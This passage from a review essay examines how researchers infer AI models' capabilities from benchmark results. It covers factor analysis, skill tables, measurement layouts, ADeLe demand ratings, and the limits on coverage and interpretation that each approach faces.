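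Kearns also tested how well the new method predicts the scores of stronger models. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how these capabilities related to the omitted subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). A single subtask, "Temporal sequences", accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error. Kearns did not run this test on the ordinary factor model or on rescaling alone, so the results can't show whether the size term improves predictions.

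The structured capabilities model is only partly a test of theory. Kearns fixed the role of size in advance but left the loadings free, and recommends confirmatory analysis as a next step. The data are also observational, as Kearns acknowledges, so they can't establish that size causes the capabilities. Including size is still a sensible precaution, especially when models range from under one billion parameters to more than 100 billion.

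### Tables of required skills

Factor models usually start from whole tests, but a *diagnostic model* starts from single items. Researchers make a table, called a Q-matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each skill. They enter a 1 wherever an item needs a skill. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces this table to educational research from 1983. Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which needs addition and subtraction.

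The simplest diagnostic models treat each skill as something a system either has or lacks. They allow for *slips*, where a system with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and *guesses*, where a system without them answers correctly. Researchers also have to choose how skills combine. Under an AND rule, the system needs every listed skill. Under an OR rule, any one of them is enough, which suits problems that can be solved in several ways.

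Suppose a system answers 3 + 4 correctly but gets 3 + 4 − 1 wrong. Slips happen 10% of the time and guesses succeed 20% of the time, and before the test each skill was as likely to be present as absent. Under the AND rule, the probability of these two results depends on the system's skills:

- **Addition only:** 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- **Subtraction only:** 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- **Neither:** 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
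- **Both:** 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

These add up to 1.13. The system can add in two of the four cases, so the probability that it can add is (0.72 + 0.09) / 1.13, or 72%. The probability that it can subtract is (0.16 + 0.09) / 1.13, or 22%. This is a rough diagnosis based on two answers, and more items would make it firmer.

The result depends on the table being right. If the system failed because it misread the minus sign, the model would still attribute the failure to a lack of subtraction skill, since the table has no column for reading symbols. A simple table also leaves out how much of a skill an item needs, which ADeLe's demand levels record. Subtracting 1 from 7 and subtracting one ten-digit number from another would have identical rows.

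Making the table takes a lot of work. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) relies on experts to define one for financial language models, but *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expert-made tables are hard to maintain as benchmarks grow and change. *SkillEval* (2026) describes an automated alternative, in which GPT-4o mini listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 items. Without an agreed vocabulary, a language model can easily give the same skill several names. GPT-4o mini produced 13,276 different labels, more labels than items, so similar ones had to be grouped afterwards.

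In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a language model and human experts to define 35 mathematical abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others are thinking processes, such as solving problems in several steps. The language model proposed abilities for each item and arranged them in a hierarchy. Experts then reviewed the whole hierarchy, but only a random 10% of the item labels.

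Zhang and colleagues then tested 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. They estimated the abilities with multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model a separate level for every ability. For each ability that an item needs, they subtracted the item's difficulty from the model's level. They used a neural network to turn these differences into a chance of success, and constrained it so that a higher ability can never reduce this chance.

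Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in every benchmark. For 14 of these, the estimates from any two benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5. These correlations are encouraging, but they don't show that the 14 abilities are separate. If some models were better at all mathematics, they would rank high on every ability in every benchmark, and the correlations would be similar. A stronger test would be whether models' algebra estimates on one benchmark correlate more strongly with their algebra estimates on another than with their geometry estimates.

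The predictions for new items have a similar problem. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 from one benchmark to another, while the baselines, which had no information about the new items and could only guess, scored about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues gave every new item the same default difficulty, so their predictions had to rely on the skill table. The table clearly contains useful information, but perhaps only because harder items need more skills or rarer ones. A single difficulty rating for each item might have predicted nearly as well.

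### Inferring abilities from features of a task

Suppose a software agent has to fetch a reward that has disappeared behind a wall. It may fail because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist (*object permanence*), because it has forgotten where the reward was, or because it can't get around the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*.

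Their models, called *measurement layouts*, connect the features of a task to a system's abilities and then to its chance of success. They first tried the method on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. The calculation has four steps:

1. Researchers record the features of each task, including the reward's size, its distance and whether it starts behind the agent.
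2. They subtract the distance, with an adjustment for direction, from the agent's navigation ability. A logistic function turns the difference into a chance of reaching the reward. They calculate the chance of seeing it in a similar way from its size and the agent's visual ability.
3. They multiply the two chances, since good eyesight doesn't help an agent that can't move, and allow for some random noise.
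4. A computer works backwards from the agent's actual successes and failures to find which abilities would make those results likely.

The last step gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The agent Juohmaru, which succeeded in 54% of the tasks, had a navigation ability of 2.50, give or take 1.08, on a scale from 0 to 5.3. The scale comes from distances in the arena, so the number has a concrete meaning. Another agent, sparklemotion, often failed in ways that task difficulty didn't explain, and the method gave it low abilities and a higher level of noise.

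Burden and colleagues profiled 68 agents, building each profile only from that agent's results on 69 tasks. They could do this because measurement layouts, unlike item response theory, take the tasks' demands as known, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out.

Burden and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, which is rare in this field. One team simulated 30 agents with particular strengths and weaknesses, and another tried to work out those profiles from the agents' results on tests of object permanence. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was very good at finding single weaknesses in otherwise capable agents.

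The method failed to detect the "fraudsters", simulated agents that imitated object permanence with a shortcut, such as going to where the reward was last visible. Another simulated agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout didn't include the type of task, so the team wrongly concluded that this agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The typical error in object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout and 0.28 for all 30 agents. The method therefore works well when researchers have thought of the right features, but it can give a confident wrong answer when they haven't.

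### Fewer models, more assumptions

Confirmatory factor analysis, like exploratory factor analysis, needs data from many AI models. A count of 4,000 overstates the number of distinct models, since many leaderboard entries are slightly altered or merged versions of the same few. Hardy and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the effects of size and tuning, but not when they compare the six structures. Diagnostic models also need many test-takers if each item's difficulty is to be estimated from the answers, and Zhang and colleagues had only 41 answers to each item.

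Measurement layouts work with a single system, but researchers then have to make more assumptions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used them to profile six AI systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They gave every capability the same weight because, they explain, one system's results can't show whether a capability matters more for success or the system has more of it. With many systems, they could have estimated the weights.

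Prunty and colleagues also changed their list of capabilities considerably. They began with 18 from psychology and cognitive science, and had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark items on how much of each capability they required. The two models hardly agreed on attention or on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. Many of the other 16 had ratings that rose and fell together, because difficult items tend to require several capabilities at once. The researchers merged these into eight.

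The reduction to eight happened before any of the six systems' answers entered the analysis, so it reflects which capabilities these benchmarks can separate, not how the systems' abilities divide. Even if two capabilities always occur together in the items, an employee may need one without the other at work. To separate them, researchers would have to write items that require a lot of one and little of the other, as Burden and colleagues did with simple control tasks in their test of object permanence.

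## Coverage: which capabilities each approach can miss

Factor analysis can miss a capability if the models don't differ in it or no test requires it. A predefined taxonomy can miss one because nobody thought to list it, and listing it helps little if very few test items require it. Both approaches would miss some weaknesses of recent models.

### When every model has the skill

Suppose an analyst gives four models two tests of the same skill, such as summarising reports, and later gives the same tests to their four successors:

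| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20 | 25 |
| Older B | 45 | 40 |
| Older C | 70 | 75 |
| Older D | 90 | 85 |
| Successor A | 97 | 98 |
| Successor B | 98 | 98 |
| Successor C | 97 | 97 |
| Successor D | 98 | 97 |

The two tests correlate at 0.98 among the older models, so the analyst will find a factor and can name it after the skill. The analyst will not find that factor among the successors, where the correlation is zero, even though every successor summarises better than any older model.

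The remaining one-point gaps are probably due to chance. On a test with 400 items, a model that can solve 97.5% of such items will typically score about 0.8 points too high or too low. Putting the scores on a common scale stretches these gaps until they count as much as the earlier 70-point gap between the weakest and strongest models.

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis also misses a skill that nearly every model lacks. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Their predefined list recorded the gap, but a factor analysis could not have found this skill if every model in it had scored zero.

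An analyst can sometimes recover the factor by using harder tests. If the four successors score 30, 50, 65 and 85 on one harder test and similarly on another, the two tests will correlate. This won't work if the successors really are equally good at the skill.

Another remedy is to keep the older models in the table, because a narrow set of models can hide a capability they share. Across all eight models, the two tests correlate at 0.99. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If developers improved two unrelated skills over the same period, scores on both will also rise together, and a broad set of models can make them look like one capability.

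In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call a population of models a very volatile reference point and want to compare AI systems with people instead. They acknowledge that human samples are also biased, since researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit. Still, the range of human abilities won't change much between model releases.

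### How much the two conditions explain

The ADeLe Team trusts a factor analysis only if it uses a stable population and a diverse set of tests. The team adds that AI systems and people may need different tests, just as children and adults do.

The team blames the conflicting factor counts mainly on failures to meet these two conditions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors changed in the few months between Burnell's 2023 study and Ilić's first version, but those two studies also used different tests. To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would have to give the same tests to successive generations of models and analyse the results in the same way. Isolating the effect of the tests would require giving different sets of tests to the same models.

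Neither comparison is available for the conflicting studies, so the two conditions are better supported as warnings than as an explanation of the conflict. The arithmetic for the eight models shows that a change of population can remove a factor, but not that this happened between 2023 and 2025.

A wider choice of tests doesn't always produce more factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, instruction following and command-line tasks, a wider range than the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

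Every benchmark had a high loading on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor explains 59% of the variation in models' scores on the exam and 89% on the science questions. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The loadings may also be high partly because the 156 models probably range from very weak to very strong.

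### Weaknesses the ten benchmarks didn't show

To look for abilities that these benchmarks miss, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions in people:

- **Raven's Progressive Matrices:** The test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which pattern completes it.
- **Spatial Working Memory:** The test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one.
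- **Wisconsin Card Sorting Test:** The test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice from feedback when the rule changes.

They gave text and image versions to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the box test, the models could see all their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them. They still had to use the record to decide where to look next. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses without an avoidable mistake. These are some of the results for the harder version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token:

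| Test-taker | Text only | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| People who could see their earlier moves | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The best models matched people on text but fell behind on images, and the same happened with Raven's matrices. People in an earlier study solved 81% of the image puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28% and the best of the ten models, Qwen3-VL, solved 49%. On the text puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54% in the multiple-choice version and people averaged 43%.

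The tests don't fully isolate the abilities they are named after. In about 83 of its 144 guesses on the hard image version, Claude Sonnet 4 named a box that didn't exist, which suggests that it couldn't read the grid. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with a text description that added no new information. Much of the weakness is therefore in using images, and none of the ten benchmarks in the factor analysis mainly tests vision.

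The comparison with people is also rough, because only 11 people took the box and card tests and nine took the text puzzles. Most were in their twenties. All ten models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so some of these gaps may have closed. The results still illustrate how a large factor analysis can overlook a serious weakness in an ability that its tests don't require.

Adding the three new tests to the analysis might not produce a second factor. A model's average score on them correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the two averages ranked the models in much the same order. The image version of Raven's matrices is the most likely exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks, but with ten models the true correlation could still be moderate.

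### Jagged abilities and a single factor

Shared weaknesses also bear on the ADeLe Team's objection that jagged abilities are inconsistent with only one to three factors. In these invented scores, all three models are bad at reading clocks:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 95 | 20 |

Every pair of tests correlates perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet model C does very well in law and fails 80% of the clock problems. The low average on the clock test doesn't affect the factor, because correlations don't depend on averages.

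People who call a model jagged are comparing its results on different tasks against some standard of how hard those tasks should be. For example, a score of 20% on reading clocks is surprising only if people find clocks easy to read. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it doesn't need such a standard. It can therefore yield a single factor even when all the models share a weakness.

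Haznitrama and colleagues measured jaggedness more directly by checking whether models and people found the same versions of the box and card tests difficult. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.72 and 0.79). For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that a model tended to do relatively well where people struggled and badly where they did well. The 156-model analysis could produce a single factor even if every model in it had a profile like this.

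The charge of inconsistency is therefore mistaken, but it raises a practical problem. An accounting firm that compares models only by their factor scores would not learn that all of them misread scanned invoices. To find that out, it would have to look at the original results, or at a profile that compares the models with people.

### What a written list leaves out

A predefined list can still show a gap that every model shares, provided that someone has put the ability on the list and found test items for it. Lists drawn from human psychology are most likely to miss abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind expect such abilities to appear, and they also think that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for AI.

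A list can also miss a division within an ability. Psychologists define reasoning about unfamiliar problems the same way whether the problems use words or pictures, and Haznitrama and colleagues rely on this definition to justify their text version of Raven's matrices. GPT-5 solved about twice as many of the text puzzles as of the image puzzles. A taxonomy with a single entry for reasoning would average the two results and hide this gap. DeepMind advises testing each faculty with both text and images, which would reveal the gap only if evaluators reported the two results separately.

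Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave creativity off their list because it is hard to judge objectively, although they include abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. They also leave out *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks. They think evaluators should measure these separately.

Propensities can decide whether a system succeeds at a task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, even if both can calculate these averages. More of a capability generally helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues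 estimate the range of a propensity within which a system is likely to succeed.

Researchers pushed models from six families towards opposite extremes on four propensities, including caution about risk and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. Propensities probably have a smaller effect in ordinary use, because the experiment exaggerated them and used easy tasks in which they would decide the result. Still, the experiment shows that even a complete list of capabilities would leave out propensities, which evaluators also need for their forecasts.

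Factor analysis does not distinguish capabilities from propensities. If cautious models lose points on several tests, their caution can produce a factor that the analyst may mistake for a capability.

### Listed capabilities with few items

A capability on the list may still have too few items behind it. ADeLe includes social cognition, but most of the benchmarks in its battery don't require any. Zhou and colleagues estimate each ability only from items on which no other demand is higher, which leaves very different numbers of items, according to the supplement to their *Nature* article:

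| Ability | Items used for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 7,023 |
| Everyday knowledge | 4,843 |
| Logical reasoning | 3,286 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 618 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 343 |
| Verbal expression | 290 |

The estimates at the bottom of this table are much less certain. At demand level 5, the 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate was on average 17 percentage points wide for social cognition and 2 points wide for applied sciences. A chart of the 18 abilities gives these two the same space, so a reader could easily assume their estimates are equally reliable.

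Zhou and colleagues wanted the battery to represent the benchmarks that AI researchers use, so they didn't choose items to fill every level of every scale. Its gaps therefore mostly reflect the field's neglect of social and spatial tasks. The problem is worse for factor analysts who draw on the same benchmarks. A few hundred social items spread across many benchmarks would hardly affect the total scores, so no social factor would appear. With ADeLe, researchers can at least identify and count those items.

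Some combinations of demands are also rare. Items that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logical reasoning or critical thinking as well, so evaluators can't easily use the current battery to test a system that is good at one of these abilities and bad at another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should select items more carefully for future versions.

The first version of ADeLe is text-only, so it would also have missed the weakness with images that Haznitrama and colleagues found. It has no dimension for acting over many steps or using tools, though much of the work companies now give AI agents requires these abilities.

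### Trends in 21 models

These gaps limit what a 2026 analysis can show about progress over time. The analysis used ADeLe profiles of 21 language models, combined the 18 abilities into ten groups, and fitted a straight line for each group to the best models at each date. Abilities rose in all ten groups with no sign of levelling off, and the line fitted well in every group except attention.

In every group, both the line and at least one model had passed level 5, the battery's highest level. The analysts warn that the scores of the strongest models now depend on how reliably they solve questions well below their limits.

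The analysts also compared the models with 13- and 14-year-olds, using human results that Romero and colleagues collected for 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They could compare them in only seven of the ten groups, because the other three had too little data or gave fragile results. In those seven, the best models overtook a student at about the top fifth of the age group in 2023 or 2024.

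Several model families, including Claude, were missing. Adding a strong model could raise the best result at a given date but not lower it, so the analysts probably underestimated the leading models' capabilities at some dates.

They also point out that the method can hide a weakness. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, and it fails an item that demands 4 in formal sciences and 3 in natural sciences. Because the formal sciences demand is higher, the method counts the failure against the model's formal sciences ability and leaves the item out of the natural sciences estimate. The profile would then make the model's abilities look more even than they are.

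The analysts see mild evidence that AI could surpass the best humans in every ability even if its abilities stay uneven, since the weakest ones are also improving. They call the evidence mild because the tests were text-only and excluded agents. That caution is justified, because a trend in the tested abilities can't rule out slower progress in those the tests leave out.

Both approaches would benefit from a wider range of tests. In Automated Capability Discovery, one language model generates new tasks and another attempts them, and the results help decide which tasks to try next. This applies discovery to the tests as well as the scores, and it could reveal abilities or weaknesses that no benchmark maker had thought of. Researchers would still need to check that the new tasks make sense and are graded correctly, and the model that generates the tasks may miss the same things as the models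 it tests.

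## Interpretability: what a capability score means

Even a complete list of capabilities would be of little use to the accounting firm if nobody could explain the scores. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, the best model scored 3.58 for reasoning, which places it about three and a half standard deviations above the average of 29 models on whatever a group of tests had in common. In an ADeLe profile, a model might score 4.3 for logical reasoning, which means that it should solve about half of the items with a logical demand of 4.3 and no higher demand of another kind. Neither explanation settles whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the score measures.

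### Naming a factor

Ryan Burnell, the study's first author, labelled each of the 27 tasks with the main ability it seemed to test. The team used these labels to interpret the three factors that the analysis produced. These are some of the labels and loadings for the factor they named "reasoning":

| Test | Burnell's label | Loading on "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (resisting popular misconceptions) | Domain knowledge | 1.03 |
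| BBQ (social bias) | Inductive reasoning | 1.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mathematical reasoning | 0.96 |
| CivilComments (recognising toxic comments) | Comprehension | 0.83 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Fluid reasoning | 0.46 |
| bAbI (deductions from short stories) | Deductive reasoning | 0.40 |
| Dyck (closing brackets in the right order) | Deductive reasoning | 0.28 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Commonsense reasoning | 0.10 |

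Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate. The factor's name has some basis, since ten of the 27 tasks have "reasoning" in their labels and seven of those load more strongly on this factor than on the other two. But the task with the strongest loading is one that Burnell had labelled as knowledge, and recognising toxic comments loads much more strongly than either test of deduction.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that models do well on TruthfulQA and BBQ by working out answers on the spot instead of relying on stored knowledge. They add that the factor may mainly reflect complex inductive reasoning, which would explain the weak results for deduction. Inductive reasoning doesn't fit GSM8K very well, though, since its problems mostly require step-by-step calculation. The name "benefit from instruction tuning" might suit the factor almost as well, because the two OpenAI models that dominate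 it were both large and instruction-tuned. An accounting firm would probably draw different conclusions from that name than from "reasoning".

The labels are one expert's opinion, and they aren't entirely consistent. The study's table lists HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues, as domain knowledge, while the text describes it as a commonsense reasoning task. A fairer check would be to have several people label new tests without seeing scores, predict from the factor's name which tests will load on it, and then run the tests.

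A factor's name can also depend on the choice of rotation. Burnell and colleagues report that a rotation with uncorrelated factors gives very similar results to theirs. This is mildly reassuring, but both rotations favor solutions in which each test loads on few factors. An equally valid description has one general ability plus some contrasts, and perhaps none of its factors would deserve the name "reasoning".

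### Differences between models and processes inside them

Once a factor has a name, people tend to treat it as a thing inside each system, a mistake philosophers call *reification*. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that, without further evidence, a factor computed from differences between people's test scores doesn't describe a process within any one person.

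For example, experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so in a large group, speed and accuracy will load on one factor, which an analyst could call typing skill. But when a single typist speeds up, they usually make more mistakes. The factor correctly describes how typists differ from one another, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of typing faster would wrongly expect fewer mistakes.

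A reasoning factor among language models could arise without any shared process inside them, as in Burnham's "contingent" world, where developers improve separate abilities at the same time. Two models could also get equal factor scores in different ways, one by calculating and the other by recognising familiar problems.

To find out what happens in a single model, researchers have to change that model, for instance by training it further on mathematics and checking whether its scores on the other tests with high loadings rise too. A developer who wants to repair a weakness needs this evidence, but a buyer choosing between existing models can often do without it, because a factor describes how those models differ.

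### Do the ratings match the labels?

ADeLe names its scales and defines them in writing before any model takes a test. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage over factors, which researchers must identify afterwards. In their view, a score describes a capability only if the evaluation accounts for the items' demands or difficulty, so they don't call a percentage score for each subject a capability.

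A clear definition helps only if the ratings follow it. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with a consensus of human raters using an index called rWG:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings).

rWG is 1 when raters agree completely and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. If all six levels from 0 to 5 are equally likely, random ratings have a variance of 2.92. When one rater gives an item a 3 and another gives it a 4, the variance is 0.5 and rWG is 0.83. When they give it a 2 and a 4, the variance is 2 and rWG drops to 0.31.

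Average agreement was 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. So the results don't depend on one company's model, though a weak model gives noticeably worse ratings. An average of 0.86 is good agreement, but the ratings could still differ by one level on many items. One level matters because each step is supposed to represent a tenfold drop in the number of people who can solve an item.

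The index can also overstate agreement. Suppose 95% of items require no social cognition and the other 5% require it at level 2. A rater who gave every item a 0 would get an average rWG of 0.97 while missing every social item. For abilities that few items require, agreement on the items with higher ratings would be more informative than the average across all items.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model rated documents from 0 to 5 on three attitudes, such as concern about safety. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, but the paper warns that "consistency is not validity". It recommends checking whether a rating correlates more strongly with an independent measure of the same attitude than with measures of related attitudes.

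Human experts can't settle the question alone either. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce most entries in experts' tables of the skills that test items require. But it describes an expert's table as "a specification rather than a ground truth" and recommends also comparing it with test-takers' answers. ADeLe does better than most predefined lists here, because Zhou and colleagues test whether its ratings predict success.

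Raters may also put items in the right order but space them wrongly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared a scale of hate speech calibrated on human annotations with one calibrated on annotations by language models. Both scales put the comments in much the same order, and the milder categories, such as insults, had similar spacing. The most severe categories, such as calls for violence or genocide, were much further apart on the models' scale. This is a reason to check the spacing of ADeLe's top levels, where most of the strongest models' failures now occur, but it isn't evidence of an error in ADeLe, because hate speech is a very different subject from logic.

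### Are the 18 dimensions distinct?

Zhou and colleagues report that the demands on different scales are moderately correlated across the battery. But for every pair of scales, they found items rated differently on the two, which they take as a sign that the capabilities may be distinct.

These correlations describe the items rather than the models, so two demands can be weakly correlated even if every model that is good at one is also good at the other.

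Better evidence comes from cases in which models' abilities change separately, as knowledge and reasoning do in the ADeLe profiles. This supports distinguishing knowledge from reasoning, but it doesn't show that models have eleven separate elemental capabilities, or that "identifying relevant information" and "critical thinking processes" are different abilities.

### Benchmarks that don't match their names

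The ratings are more immediately useful for checking benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues judge on two properties. A benchmark has *sensitivity* if it includes enough items at every level of the ability it is meant to test. It has *specificity* if its items don't also require other abilities. Many popular benchmarks lack one or both.

A benchmark based on civil service exams is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about time, but its questions are nearly all of medium difficulty, so it can't distinguish among weak models or among strong ones.

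Poor specificity can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model is better at logic and another is better at recalling law. The second could easily score higher on a "logic" benchmark full of legal questions. A company that relied on the benchmark's name to choose a model for logic would then buy the worse one.

The standard for specificity is too strict if taken literally. Zhou and colleagues fault benchmarks for any demand above zero on other dimensions, but nearly every written question requires some verbal comprehension, and they acknowledge elsewhere that items requiring a single capability hardly exist. A level 1 demand for comprehension does no harm if every model in the comparison has level 4 comprehension. An unwanted demand matters only if it is high enough to cause failures among the models being compared, so the same benchmark can be fine for today's best models but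 misleading for small ones.

### How much do language models reason?

Researchers who disagree about whether language models can reason often rely on different benchmarks. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues examine 20 more benchmarks that others have presented as tests of reasoning, and they propose asking "how much do LLMs reason?" instead of "can LLMs reason?".

With the simplest characteristic curve, a model with a logical ability of 3 should solve 73% of items at level 2 and 27% at level 4. Two researchers with correct results would therefore report opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason if one tested it only on the easier items and the other only on the harder ones.

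Failures caused by other demands can also be mistaken for a lack of reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues argue that volume and the effects of step-by-step reasoning distorted the conclusions of two further papers. For example, a model that gets each move of a 1,000-move puzzle right 99.9% of the time will complete the puzzle only 37% of the time, even if no move requires much logic.

An ability score clearly improves on a yes-or-no debate about behaviour, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the models. A sceptic who believes that models only match patterns from their training could accept an ability of 4.3 and attribute it to pattern-matching. ADeLe's rating for atypicality helps a little, because success on unfamiliar problems is harder to explain by memory. But GPT-4o, which assigns the rating, can only estimate whether a problem is unfamiliar, since it has no list of what each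 model saw in training.

### When an ability estimate misleads

According to the 2026 analysis of 21 models, ADeLe's way of selecting items for each estimate can make an uneven profile look more even than it is, and the effect can be large. For example, a model might have an ability of 6 in logic and 1 in chemistry. If half of the level 4 logic items also demand level 3 in chemistry and the other half demand no chemistry, the model would probably fail many items in the first half because of the chemistry, which would lower its logic estimate.

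If the weaker ability decides the result, the model solves 88% of the pure logic items and 12% of the ones that also need chemistry. Its average is 50%, which an evaluator would expect from a model with a logical ability of 4. The estimate falls by two levels although the model's logic is unchanged. A developer might then spend months improving the model's logic instead of its chemistry.

The estimate also ignores how many demands are high at once. One question might require level 5 logic and very little else, while another requires level 5 on five scales, including logic. A model with an ability of 5 on all five scales has a 50% chance on the first question. If the second question needs all five abilities and they succeed or fail independently, the model has only a 3% chance on it. Both questions count as level 5 for the logic curve. A failure on the second also lowers the estimates for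 all five abilities, even if the model lacked only one of them.

Capability scores based on demand ratings can also be too high when one ability substitutes for another. An example from the analysis of the 21 models is a question about the distance between two remote villages, accompanied by documents that give distances and angles to other places. A careful solver can calculate the answer from these, so a rater would probably judge that the question demands a lot of attention and quantitative reasoning. But a model that happened to know the distance could answer without calculating anything, and would get credit for mathematics it hadn't done. Demand levels are properties of an item only if solvers approach it roughly as the rater expects.

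These problems weaken Zhou and colleagues' claim that their method allows "*causal* explanation". They say an evaluator can attribute a failure to an ability that falls short of a demand, and can then ask what would happen if the ability were higher or the demand lower. But the match between demands and failures is a correlation. Items that demand a lot of logic might also be longer or contain more unusual notation, and either could cause the model to fail.

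Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting level 4 logic puzzles to need only level 2 logic, while keeping the length, subject and notation the same. If a model with a logical ability of 2 then went from solving few of them to solving about half, that would be good evidence that the logic had caused its failures. If its results hardly changed, the explanation the firm got from the profile would be clear but wrong. ADeLe's scales make such an experiment easier to design because researchers can use them to decide what to change and what to hold constant.

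### Do human categories fit language models?

Interpreting a capability score through a category such as reasoning, which psychologists developed for people, assumes that the category describes something similar in a model. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt this. Psychologists calibrated their tests on people, so the link between a test question and an ability may differ in a language model. The ability may also have no counterpart in a model, because human abilities developed in creatures with bodies and social lives.

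Psychologists have a standard check, called *measurement invariance testing*, for whether a test works the same way in two groups. They ask whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether people of equal ability get equal scores regardless of their group. If the items belong to different factors in the two groups, comparing the groups' scores has no clear meaning.

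Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the answers of people and three language models to two established personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have those traits.

*Personality Without Persons?* tested language models on the Big Five, the most common set of human personality traits. Rewriting made the questions more suitable for language models, but the five factors still didn't appear. Scores on four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so the test hardly distinguished one model from another.

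*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) had language models answer workplace surveys in the role of particular people. Each answer could look plausible, but the pattern across answers was wrong because the models often gave matching answers to sets of questions that people answer differently. For instance, people distinguish between doing their own job well and helping out beyond it. A model in the role of a "hardworking" employee tended to agree with questions about both to the same degree, apparently because it treated the whole role as one positive trait.

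*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) instead follows factor analysts and examines what structure emerges when a varied set of models answers human questionnaires, without assuming that the human traits will reappear. It also cites evidence that rewording a prompt can substantially change a model's questionnaire scores.

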